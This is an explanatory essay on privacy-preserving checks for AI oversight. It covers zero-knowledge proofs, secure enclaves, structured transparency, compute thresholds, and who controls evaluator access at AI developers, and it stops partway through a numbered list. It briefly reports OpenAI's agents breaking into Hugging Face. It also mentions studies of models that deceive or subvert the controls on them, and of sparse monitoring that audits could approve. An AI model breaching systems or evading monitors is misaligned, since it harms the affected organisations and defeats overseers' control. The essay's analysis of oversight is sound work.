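# Who decides what privacy-preserving AI oversight systems reveal

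## What does a privacy-preserving check reveal, and what must someone decide first?

A privacy-preserving check lets one party confirm a fact about another party's private data without receiving the data. In AI oversight, the private data may be a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), the text a company trained it on, or a data centre's activity logs. Companies guard these as trade secrets, and governments may guard them for national security, but regulators, auditors and rival states want assurance about what the data contain. Computer scientists call the party making a claim the prover and the party checking it the verifier. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) apply both terms to companies, governments and any outside body that might inspect them.

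Handing over the records would settle most questions but reveal too much. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a driver's licence. A barman needs to know only whether a customer is old enough to drink, but her licence also shows her name, address, height and eye colour. If she cut out the birth date and showed him only that, he could not tell whose it was. Once he has read the rest, no technical barrier stops him from passing it on. The researchers favour structured transparency, which means designing an information flow so that agreed parties learn agreed facts and nothing else.

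Every privacy-preserving check needs a disclosure rule, which specifies who learns what from the check, when, and in what form. A rule-setter is any person or body that can write, approve or change that rule. Cryptography and secure hardware can enforce the rule very precisely, but people have to choose it.

### Four techniques

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. In the European Union's age-verification scheme, for example, a visitor to a restricted website sends it a proof that she meets the age threshold. According to ageverification.dev, the scheme's own portal, the site does not receive her identity or date of birth and cannot link her visit to her visits elsewhere. The proof must be sound, meaning that it is infeasible to construct a convincing proof of a false claim. It must also be zero-knowledge, meaning that it does not help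 the verifier work out the secret data behind the claim. When that data is large, the prover usually begins by publishing a commitment, a short cryptographic fingerprint that fixes the data without disclosing it, so that nobody can swap in different data afterwards.

Secure multi-party computation lets several people compute a result together without showing each other their inputs. In principle it can handle any computation, though the participants may have to exchange many messages. Suppose three colleagues want to know their average salary without revealing their own. Each splits her salary into three random-looking numbers that add up to it, keeps one, and gives one to each of the others. Each then adds up the three numbers she holds and announces the subtotal. The three subtotals add up to the total of the salaries, and dividing by three gives the average. With only two colleagues, the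 protocol would still give the correct average, but each could work out the other's salary by subtracting her own from the total.

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a chip that runs code its operator cannot read or alter. Many phones match fingerprints in such an area, and a banking app receives only "match" or "no match". For a remote verifier, the chip also provides attestation, a signed statement of which code it is running. In the process Baker and colleagues describe for AI, the parties agree on a program after reading its source, then encrypt their data so that only that program on specific hardware can use it, and the hardware signs the result. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with the AI developer Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that builds privacy software. The method depends on the security of the chip, whereas a zero-knowledge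 proof depends on mathematics. Baker and colleagues doubt that present chips would hold up against a determined attacker, citing Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities that came to light during 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind.

Differential privacy limits what a published result gives away about any one person in the data. A survey on an embarrassing subject can use it with nothing more than a coin. Each respondent flips in private and answers truthfully on heads; on tails she flips again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone whose true answer is yes says "yes" three times in four, and someone whose true answer is no says it one time in four, so a single "yes" proves little. If a share p of the population would truthfully say yes, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2, from which the pollster can estimate p. The general definition requires that for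 any two datasets D and D′ differing in one person's record, and any set S of results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S],

where M is the randomised procedure and ε (epsilon) measures the permitted leakage. The coin survey has a ratio of 3 and so an ε of about 1.1. A smaller ε means more noise and a blurrier statistic, and the definition gives no guidance on where to stop.

### The function comes first

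These techniques differ in how they work and in whom the parties have to trust, but all of them compute a function that someone chose beforehand. If x is the private data and f is the function, the verifier learns f(x), whatever it can deduce from f(x), and nothing more. In a zero-knowledge proof, f tests whether x meets a condition. In the colleagues' case, f is the average, and in a trusted execution environment, f is whatever the attested program computes. Differential privacy makes random noise part of f.

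The security guarantees hold for any function f. If f(x) = x, the verifier receives the entire secret over a secure channel. If f returns "compliant" for every input, the verifier receives a correct, unforgeable and worthless answer. No theorem in the field distinguishes either function from a sensible one. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), for example, describes a proof that a developer trained a model with differential privacy, in which each step shows that the software clipped the influence of individual examples and added "the declared noise". The proof does not establish whether the developer declared enough noise, so someone has to decide that separately.

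A disclosure rule must also set how many questions the verifier may ask. Suppose a regulator may ask whether a company's largest training run exceeded any size the regulator chooses. Each answer is only yes or no, but if each question halves the remaining range, ten questions narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width. A rule that allows unlimited questions therefore lets the regulator learn the run's size as precisely as it wants.

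Someone must also decide who may see the tests. Baker and colleagues note that a prover who cannot see them can still protect itself by confirming that they output only "pass" or "fail", or by having the agreed program block access to individual weights. Showing the prover the tests would reassure it further but make them easier to game.

Whoever drafts the specification even decides whether to use a privacy technique at all. EDRi, the European network of digital rights groups, objected in *Why the EU age-verification tool does not solve privacy concerns* that the EU blueprint then in force said only that apps "SHOULD" use zero-knowledge proofs, where "SHALL" would have required them to. The August 2026 revision made such proofs the mandatory mechanism, with the plain presentation of a digital document as a fallback. The cryptography was available under both versions, and what a website could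 learn depended on the wording of the specification. Bluemke and colleagues treat this problem separately in their framework, as flow governance, because a flow can satisfy every privacy and verification requirement and still leave open who may modify it.

### Checks on compute, models and evaluations

AI oversight applies these techniques to three kinds of claim. A compute check concerns how much calculation a party's chips performed, and on what. Baker and colleagues propose that companies and cloud providers confidentially declare their large clusters and how they use them. Verifiers would then look for undeclared work, for instance by comparing the chips' power draw with what the declared jobs should need. This search matters for any cryptographic proof, because a proof about a set of logs cannot show that the logs are complete.

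A model check verifies which model produced an answer or how that model was trained. In *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025), a provider publishes a commitment to its model's weights, then attaches to each answer a proof that the committed model produced it. Proofs of training show that the weights came from a particular dataset by a particular procedure. ZkAudit, described in the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), starts from a proof of training and then lets auditors request "an arbitrary function F" of the committed data and weights. A rule-setter would have to decide what F computes.

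An evaluation check measures how a model performs on a test, such as one for knowledge useful in building weapons. In the *zkLLMPoT* (2026) protocol, the parties must publicly fix the model's architecture, the training objective, the test sequences, a commitment to the weights, and the developer's claimed score before the private part begins. The auditor then learns that the committed weights earn that score on those sequences, and nothing more about the weights. The proof would still be sound if the sequences were easier. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes a version in which the auditor chooses the inputs, so the auditor rather than the developer controls how hard the test is.

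Baker and colleagues address only how to verify compliance with technical rules. They list how to write rules that serve a policy's purpose among the unsolved problems.

### One cluster, two answers

A compute check shows most plainly how much can hang on a definition. Take a cluster of 20,000 chips, each capable of 2 × 10^15 operations per second, running for 90 days at 40% utilisation. The European Commission (2025), in guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, gives the standard formula for estimating training compute from hardware, C = N · L · H · U: the number of chips, times the duration in seconds, times each chip's peak speed, times the average utilisation. Here that is

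20,000 × 7,776,000 × (2 × 10^15) × 0.4 ≈ 1.24 × 10^26 operations.

A regulator might ask whether any training run exceeded 10^26 operations, a threshold that appears in American law. A program that answers this must add up the operations in each run and compare the largest total with 10^26, so it needs a rule for grouping jobs into runs. If all 90 days form one run, the total is 1.24 × 10^26 and the answer is yes. If a new run begins on day 46, perhaps because the engineers saved the model and restarted it with different data, there are two runs of about 6.2 × 10^25 each and the answer is no. The chips did identical work in both cases. Either answer could be backed by a zero-knowledge proof that any competent verifier would accept, because each is correct under its own grouping rule.

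Counting the two halves of the 90 days separately makes sense if they produced two unrelated models, but adding them together makes more sense if the second half continued training the model from the first. According to the Carnegie Endowment's summary (2025), California's SB 53 includes later fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and reinforcement learning in a model's total. By contrast, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) interprets SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, as counting fine-tuning only when the starting model had already passed 10^26 operations. On that reading, the bill would not have covered two stretches of 6.2 × 10^25 operations in which the second fine-tuned the model from the first.

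Grouping is only one of the choices inside the function. Under the Commission's guidelines, providers may leave out exploratory research and failed experiments whose only contribution is what people learned from them. If a fifth of the cluster's work was of that sort, leaving it out would reduce the count to about 9.95 × 10^25, and the answer at a threshold of 10^26 would again be no. The guidelines also allow estimates within 30% of the reported figure. For 1.24 × 10^26, that range is roughly 0.87 to 1.62 × 10^26, which includes values on both sides of the threshold. The Commission published these allowances, and there are good practical reasons for each.

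Publishing the program limits the trick, because a verifier who can read it will see where the program starts a new run and can object. A verifier who receives only "no, with proof" cannot tell, even by checking the proof again, that a different grouping would have returned "yes".

### Six powers

Control over a check like this one divides into six powers, which may sit with one body or with several.

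- Writing the question: drafting the function and every definition inside it, such as what makes two stretches of work a single run.
- Approving the question: giving the draft force, so that the prover must answer it and the verifier must accept it as the test.
- Running the check: supplying the data and operating the software or hardware. Whoever does this cannot forge a sound proof, but may be able to delay the check or leave out records.
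- Seeing the answer: receiving f(x), which may go to the verifier alone, to the public, or to a short list of states.
- Changing the question: raising a threshold, rewriting a definition or loading a new program after the parties have come to rely on the old one.
- Acting on the answer: imposing a fine, halting a training run, or doing nothing.

A body that can write, approve or change the question sets the rules, even if it never sees an answer. In nuclear inspection, checking is separate from enforcement. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency checks compliance and refers apparent violations to states for enforcement, chiefly through the UN Security Council. Hardware can combine these powers. A chip built to refuse non-compliant work would both run the check and enforce the result, so changing the question would immediately change what the chip's owner could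 compute. Because of that risk, Baker and colleagues suggest that any such enforcement action should need approval from several parties.

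## What do advocates of structured transparency say about who sets the rules?

The researchers who proposed structured transparency wanted to allow inspection without letting the inspector see everything. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) set out the framework, and members of the same circle have applied it to AI, policing and relations between states. Most of them noticed that somebody has to choose the rules, but they differ on how far that choice brings back the concentrated power they hoped to avoid.

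The founding paper, *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, exists in two versions. The original abstract, which the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford still shows on its page for the paper, names three problems: copying, bundling and recursive oversight. The revised abstract adds a fourth, editing, and replaces "recursive oversight" with "recursive enforcement". The revised text uses both terms for the same problem, and "recursive oversight" describes it better. The list of authors also grew from five to nine and now includes Eric Drexler, who had proposed the name "structured transparency".

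### Why overseers accumulate information

Once a sender has given someone a copy of information, the sender cannot control what the recipient, such as the barman who reads a licence, does with it. Trask and colleagues consider this problem unsolvable and point out that it grows quickly with the size of a group. If n parties all share data with one another, each sender has to be satisfied with each recipient. That makes n(n − 1) pairings, or 6 for three parties and 380 for twenty.

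Bundling, as in the driver's licence example, forces people to share more than the recipient needs. The edit problem is that whoever stores a record can alter it before passing it on. For instance, a company that buys an audited AI model may receive a version that the developer changed after the audit.

A trusted third party deals with much of this. If 20 states send their data to one inspectorate, they need 20 relationships of trust instead of 380. The inspectorate can examine whole records, look for alterations and pass on only the relevant facts. But it also becomes the best-informed body in the arrangement and could misuse what it learns. Bluemke and colleagues call this the recursive oversight problem, or "who watches the watchers?" A second inspectorate set up to watch the first would need to see the same records, so it would need watching too.

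### The five components

Trask and colleagues divide a well-designed information flow into five components. Suppose an outside auditor tests a developer's model for knowledge useful in building weapons.

- Input privacy means that the auditor can run the test without receiving the model's weights.
- Output privacy means that nobody can work backwards from the score to the weights or the training data.
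- Input verification lets the auditor confirm that the model under test is the one the developer actually sells.
- Output verification lets the auditor confirm that the score came from running the agreed test, with nothing altered.
- Flow governance gives each party with a stake in the information a guarantee that the flow will keep to its intended use.

Bluemke and colleagues compare the five components of structured transparency to ways of protecting a letter. The envelope provides input privacy, and leaving sensitive details out of the letter provides output privacy. The signature and the wax seal provide the two kinds of verification. For flow governance, they imagine shipping the letter in a safe with a combination lock that only the intended recipient can open, but they don't say who sets the combination.

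### Watching without looking

Advocates of structured transparency address recursive oversight by letting the watcher check the data without seeing it. Trask and colleagues write that input privacy and output verification together let an auditor confirm properties of a flow "without learning anything beyond the output of targeted tests". A second auditor can confirm that the first ran the tests correctly, again without seeing the data, so the chain of oversight can grow longer without anyone in it learning more. Trask and colleagues hope this will help bring about "new types of checks and balances and fairer distributions of power".

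Structured transparency is a good way to keep overseers from knowing too much, but it does less about overseers who choose the targeted tests. Trask and colleagues give the example of credit scoring, where agencies gather personal data and often don't have to disclose how they use it. They blame this opacity for "information asymmetry and power imbalances" and propose that outside auditors evaluate a scoring algorithm's fairness while the algorithm stays secret.

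Suppose 100 people apply for loans from each of two districts, 50 in the first and 30 in the second would repay, and the bank lends to exactly those 80 people. Under a test that compares approval rates, the result is unfair treatment, because the rates are 50% and 30%. Under a test that considers only people who would repay, the result is fair treatment, because the bank approved all of them in both districts. As with the cluster's two answers, sound cryptography could support either result.

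Trask and colleagues work through three main examples: research data, household energy data and credit scoring. They propose flow governance for the first two but not for credit scoring, the example in which they complain of power imbalances. Borrowers could learn that the auditor ran a fairness test correctly, but they would have no say in what the test counted as fair.

### Who gets a share of control

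Flow governance is the component of structured transparency that should address who sets the rules. Bluemke and colleagues say a flow satisfies it if each party with "concern/standing" over the use of the information has guarantees that the flow will adhere to the intended use. To apply this definition, someone must first decide who has standing and which use was intended.

The main technical tool is secure multi-party computation, because a holder of one piece of the data who dislikes a new question can refuse to take part. Trask and colleagues write that the method "enables the selection of arbitrary parties to govern the flow". The mathematics does work for any set of holders, such as a regulator, a developer and a consumer group. It would work equally well for three departments of the same ministry, but then nobody outside the ministry could refuse a question.

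In their examples, the researchers choose the holders themselves. For energy data from smart meters, Trask and colleagues suggest consumer, environmental or privacy groups, because these are unlikely to collude against customers. For outside scrutiny of AI models, Bluemke and colleagues suggest funding bodies, members of a research collaboration and groups that protect vulnerable people. These choices are sensible, but they depend on judgements about whose interests conflict, and cryptography cannot provide those judgements. The examples include no procedure for appointing or replacing a holder, or for settling a dispute about who should be one.

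Bluemke and colleagues also describe the Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes, in which civil society researchers were to audit Twitter's and Microsoft's recommender systems, the software that decides which posts or items a user sees. The researchers would use PySyft, a privacy-preserving library. Both companies were partners in the initiative, along with the governments of the United States, France and New Zealand.

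Cryptography solves only part of flow governance. Once someone has chosen the holders and written a starting rule, it can require all the holders to agree before the question changes, so that no one holder can change it alone. But it can't determine who the holders should be or whether the starting rule is a good one. Requiring everyone's agreement also makes a bad rule hard to correct, since a holder who benefits from a badly drafted definition can block any amendment. Shared control over changes can therefore add to the power of whoever wrote the first version.

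### Ways onto the list

Bluemke and colleagues suggest several ways outsiders could gain a share of control over an AI model. Groups that pool data, computing resources or talent to build a model could govern it together. A consortium of data owners could refuse to take part unless the developer agreed to pool information about safety and accidents. A company could also "elect to share governance with an outside party" to prove that it complies with a norm or a law.

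Each route depends on something the outsider already has, such as valuable data, or on the company's invitation. A person harmed by a model she did not help build has no comparable leverage. She would need a legislature or regulator to give her standing, and that body would then be choosing the parties.

Another of their proposals would spread the power to write questions more widely. Building on Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield's proposal for "regulatory markets" for AI, they imagine a digital network in which different interest groups submit their own evaluations. Auditors would learn whether each model passed, and an app developer could verify that a model had approval for, say, conversations with children. Someone would still have to decide which evaluations developers must run and whose approval counts, because a children's charity and a trade association could submit very different tests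 for the same use.

### Norms as a source of rules

Rule-setters can start from existing norms. Bluemke and colleagues base their approach on contextual integrity, a theory developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum and others. It holds that people care less about keeping information secret than about whether it flows appropriately. Education, health care and politics have each developed norms for sharing information that protect people from harm and balance power between them. For example, a patient expects her doctor to share test results with a specialist but would object if her employer received them.

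Contextual integrity gives critics a standard that does not depend on the rule-setter's approval. A hospital may have full legal authority to adopt a rule that sends patient records to employers, but the rule would still violate the norms of medicine. The cryptographic tools provide no comparable constraint on rule-setters.

The theory is less useful where few norms are settled. Doctors and patients have had centuries to work out what to expect from each other, while governments have very little experience of inspecting each other's AI data centres. In a new field, the first workable rule may become the norm by which people judge later ones. Bluemke and colleagues seem aware of this, since they urge attention to the whole system of AI governance before its standards, software and norms "settle into place". If they are right about the timing, the people who write the early standards will influence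 what people later consider appropriate.

### Overseers who can unlock more

The advocates face a harder case in domestic security, where the people under surveillance cannot easily refuse to take part. Ben Garfinkel, who co-wrote the founding paper, discussed it in a 2018 talk at the Effective Altruism Global conference. He feared both surveillance that supports authoritarian rule and surveillance too weak to stop a small group with, for example, an engineered pathogen. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses the second danger at length in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He counts comprehensive surveillance and global governance as protection against many such threats, but also discusses their drawbacks.

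Garfinkel argued that better tools could reduce both risks. Suppose police know that one person robbed three banks and want to find out whose phone was near all three. Traditionally, they would collect the records from nearby phone towers, covering tens of thousands of people, and search for a name that appears in all three sets. Garfinkel described a 2014 protocol that gives them only the names in all three sets, perhaps one or two people.

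The same protocol would work just as well on towers near three political demonstrations. As designed, it would return the names of people who attended all three and protect everyone else's records. The privacy guarantee covers only people who don't match the query, so it matters a great deal who may run a query and for what purpose.

Garfinkel's safeguard comes from work by Joshua Kroll, who used zero-knowledge proofs to make algorithms accountable. An agency could prove to the public, without publishing the protocol's details, that it is still following the protocol the public approved and that the protocol has certain formal properties, such as fairness. But Garfinkel does not explain how the public would approve the protocol, and people who cannot read it can approve only the properties that someone has chosen to prove to them.

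In *Security without Dystopia*, Drexler (2024) offers a fuller design, with controls that include a limited "query budget", filters on what investigators may ask, time windows that seal old records, and permissions that require several key holders to agree. He combines some of these in a sketch of a system for detecting plans for hijackings, bombings or biological attacks. AI programs search rich data inside a secure boundary but can report only specific signs of a threat. Human investigators may ask a limited number of questions about particular cases. They gain access to broader information only if substantial evidence of a serious threat emerges, a step Drexler compares to issuing a subpoena.

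This last step gives the overseers considerable power. Drexler writes that revocable permissions allow them to restrict access after an abuse, "or to unlock capabilities for deeper investigation when threats are detected". If the overseers decided that a protest movement was a serious threat, the system would let investigators see more about its members, and every control would still be working as designed. Someone who receives an actual subpoena can ask a court to cancel it, but the sketch offers no equivalent to people whose data the system searches. Requiring several keys would help if the key holders were independent of one another, but Drexler reserves that requirement for "sensitive actions", and someone has to decide which actions those are.

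Drexler replies to this worry by noting that governments that use such systems are themselves subject to oversight. He also argues that openness about how a system is designed and run can build confidence among parties who distrust each other. His strongest examples are agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union that limited how and when each side could fly over or inspect the other's military sites. Each government had to live under the rules it was negotiating and could refuse to sign, unlike citizens under domestic surveillance.

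### OpenMined's doubts about the tools

OpenMined, which Trask leads, has become more critical of the tools than the founding paper was. That paper describes secure multi-party computation as an excellent example of flow governance. OpenMined's *Introduction to Attribution-Based Control (ABC)*, which announces a launch for late 2025, lists it among the technologies that protect privacy but "still fail to deliver precise control over data usage". An institution that contributes data to an AI system through these methods cannot choose which of the system's predictions its data will support.

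The proposed remedy, attribution-based control, requires that owners of data and other resources can decide how much to contribute to each prediction, and that users can decide which sources each prediction relies on. A hospital could then let its records inform cancer diagnoses while withholding them from an insurer's pricing system. The notes to Trask's interview on the podcast Computer Says Maybe describe a similar aim of learning from many sources without overriding people's control "over who sees what, when".

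OpenMined presents giving control to data owners as a cure for concentrated power, because a small group at each AI company now decides how its models behave. Owner control makes sense for patients and hospitals, but in AI oversight the owner of the data is often the company under inspection. A developer that could refuse any question about its logs would refuse the awkward ones. Inspection therefore needs another person or body that can require an answer, and whoever has that power becomes a rule-setter.

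### How much they concede

Trask and colleagues make the clearest admission near the end of the revised paper, where they separate the means of controlling information from the ends it should serve and call their tools "morally agnostic". Their example is a malevolent actor who trains an algorithm on people's online activity under perfect encryption, adds differential privacy, and then uses the results to manipulate those people. They say that one must always ask "ideal for whom?", and that the ideals of those "empowered to design the system" may differ greatly from the average user's.

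That is a substantial concession, because it grants that designers have power and may use it against the people the system affects. This can happen even if the designers mean well, since their ideals can differ from other people's. Trask and colleagues do not go so far as to say that this power might be as concentrated as the power they set out to disperse. They treat the problem as a possible misuse of the tools, and the revised abstract, unlike the original, does not mention misuse.

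Bluemke and colleagues go furthest on concentration. Besides asking who may modify a flow, they warn of "one actor effectively 'owning' the AI governance ecosystem". They mean a company whose proprietary software everyone must use, and they propose open protocols like those of the internet as a remedy. Open protocols would let anyone build a compatible tool, but they would not determine whose questions a developer has to answer. Following the researcher Elizabeth Seger, they also object that releasing a powerful model openly lets one company make a major governance decision for everyone. The same objection applies to a single body that writes the disclosure rules, although they do not make that argument.

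OpenMined openly discusses the tools' shortcomings and concentrated power, but attributes that power to the companies that build AI. Drexler opens his essay with the fear that secretive agencies will exceed their authority, and lists trust among the unsolved challenges. He says that critical systems "must satisfy demands for trust", but doesn't discuss what happens if the overseers use their power to unlock information for their own ends. Garfinkel says the least about who sets the rules in his talk. He worries about authoritarian surveillance and wants the public to be able to check that officials follow an approved protocol, but doesn't discuss who would write it.

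## Who sets the disclosure rules for AI checks today?

As of December 2026, the disclosure rules for AI checks are spread across statutes, official guidelines and private agreements. Legislators decide which developers must report on their largest models, but most tests of how those models behave depend on agreements that a developer can decline. Very few of these checks use cryptography or secure hardware. Developers usually protect their secrets by contract, by choosing which documents to hand over, or by redacting finished reports.

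### Reporting on compute and models

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks. The 20,000-chip cluster in the earlier example would pass that threshold in about a week, but would need 72 days to pass 10^26. The developer can argue that its model should not be classified this way, and the Commission can classify a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk. The Commission sees the developer's evidence, while the public gets a list of the models with systemic risk.

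The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, wrote the threshold into the Act. They also let the Commission amend it through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Parliament and the Council each have three months to object to an amendment, and can extend that period by another three. Either one can block the amendment but not rewrite it.

The counting rules have no such safeguard because they appear in the Commission's guidelines, which it can revise alone. If a revision let developers leave more of their experimental work out of the count, a model could drop below the unchanged 10^25 threshold without a vote in Parliament or the Council. The guidelines do not bind the EU's Court of Justice, which could eventually read the Act differently. Until it does, developers will probably follow the guidelines when deciding whether to notify.

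California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The legislature decides which companies must comply, but each company decides most of the specifics it will be held to. OpenAI, for example, wrote one framework to satisfy both SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, and expects to update it as its processes and legal duties change. A company that makes a material change must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It may redact trade secrets if it describes what kind of material it removed and why. It sends summaries of the risks from using models internally to the state's Office of Emergency Services, not to the public.

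California's Department of Technology must send the legislature recommendations every year, starting by 1 January 2027, for keeping the law's definitions current. A recommendation takes effect only if the legislature passes a bill, whereas a change to the EU's threshold goes through if legislators do nothing. California's procedure prevents officials from moving the threshold on their own, but an outdated definition could survive for years.

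New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. The act requires those developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. None of these laws requires a developer to prove cryptographically that it has counted its operations correctly. The company does the count itself, and an official who doubts the total has to ask for records.

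### Testing by government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models for dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks. They write their own tests and see the results, but they rely on developers for access. The AI Security Institute describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "ongoing voluntary collaborations" in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. In August 2024, CAISI, then under an earlier name, announced agreements with the same two companies for access to major models before and after release.

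A developer can stop a voluntary check by withholding the model. Citing the *Financial Times*, Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic had declined to let the UK institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The institute still had full control over its questions, but it could not put them to the model before release.

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set a 30-day window for the US government to review powerful new models. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, and PPC Land reports that Trump put off signing it after objections from industry. A president can rewrite or revoke an executive order without a vote in Congress.

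### The auditor in the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company promises to put internal controls on its models, assign an internal team to check them, and work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of its board will receive the reports.

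The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the auditor's task as assessing whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". Because the company designs the controls, the audit measures them against the company's own intentions. Suppose a company sets its monitoring software to review one in every hundred actions its AI agents take. An auditor could confirm that the software does this and give it a clean report without asking whether one in a hundred is enough.

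According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord neither establishes a common government-appointed auditor nor specifies a testing method, so it gives auditors no outside standard to cite. The companies will instead meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices, which means that the companies being audited will also mainly write any later rules.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

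Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised something more demanding. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to placing outside evaluators inside his company. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" at OpenAI too.

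Anthropic was the first to put its promise into effect. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had begun giving such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, gives the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly challenge these redactions without revealing what they cover.

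Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom than METR. The company is developing three tiers of access, with METR in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Anthropic chooses the evaluators and their tiers.

METR published its first assessment under this arrangement on 5 November, on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a summary of the redactions. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

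Readers of the assessment get a conclusion without most of the underlying data. A zero-knowledge proof would also withhold data, but it would give readers a proof they could check, whereas here they have to trust METR. That matters because METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outside researchers who might prefer a different one cannot examine it.

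OpenAI's terms have varied by project. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a pilot that ran from 21 July to 11 August. The safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on devices that stayed in the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so.

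In September, OpenAI wrote general rules for outside safety assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had published four areas and seven principles, including time to fix problems before publication. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

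*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms on which Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is to review OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception by its models. The review is to run for six weeks from early December. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part, decides on each request for more access, and may request redactions before publication. Transluce takes no payment, keeps editorial control, and will report which requests OpenAI declined. It also sends its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes there.

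Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish results about such models. OpenAI's board committee will therefore see findings about models that outsiders cannot test.

Apollo Research has a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Apollo says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it will investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them or on their successors. The newsletter writer thezvi quotes the publication terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Under those terms, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

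Apollo's access to staff is also limited. Boise State Public Radio reports that if an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

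METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledges that METR proposed a broader survey. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but will publish some of what it learns.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors can investigate. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the assessors' own announcements support much of the criticism. thezvi considers the assessors credible and their projects worthwhile, but notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Better access would not fix that, because the assessors are working on different questions.

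The terms have improved since the summer, as Apollo and Transluce can both say publicly when OpenAI's restrictions affect their conclusions. But either company could offer different terms in its next agreement. According to thezvi, Amodei published a second essay in early December with a five-part proposal for AI legislation, which could eventually make some of the rules harder for companies to change.

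### The OpenMined pilot

In 2024, OpenMined, the UK institute and Anthropic tried an arrangement in which both sides had to approve a question before anyone could run it on the data. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, explains that a developer does not want to give an evaluator its model, and the evaluator does not want to give the developer its test. The project therefore ran both inside a secure enclave (also called a trusted execution environment) on an Nvidia H100 chip in Microsoft's cloud.

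The test used GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, in place of Anthropic's private models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions, in place of the institute's confidential data. Each organisation kept its asset on its own server, using OpenMined's PySyft software, and the evaluation had four steps.

1. Each side made a mock version of its asset, with the same format but invented contents, for the researcher to inspect.
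2. The researcher, who could come from either organisation, wrote the evaluation code using the mock versions. She submitted it with policies on how the program could use the private data, how it would run and who would receive the result.
3. Reviewers at both organisations independently read the code and policies. They could verify the enclave through attestation services run by Nvidia and Microsoft, and they signed all the code that would run without seeing the other side's data.
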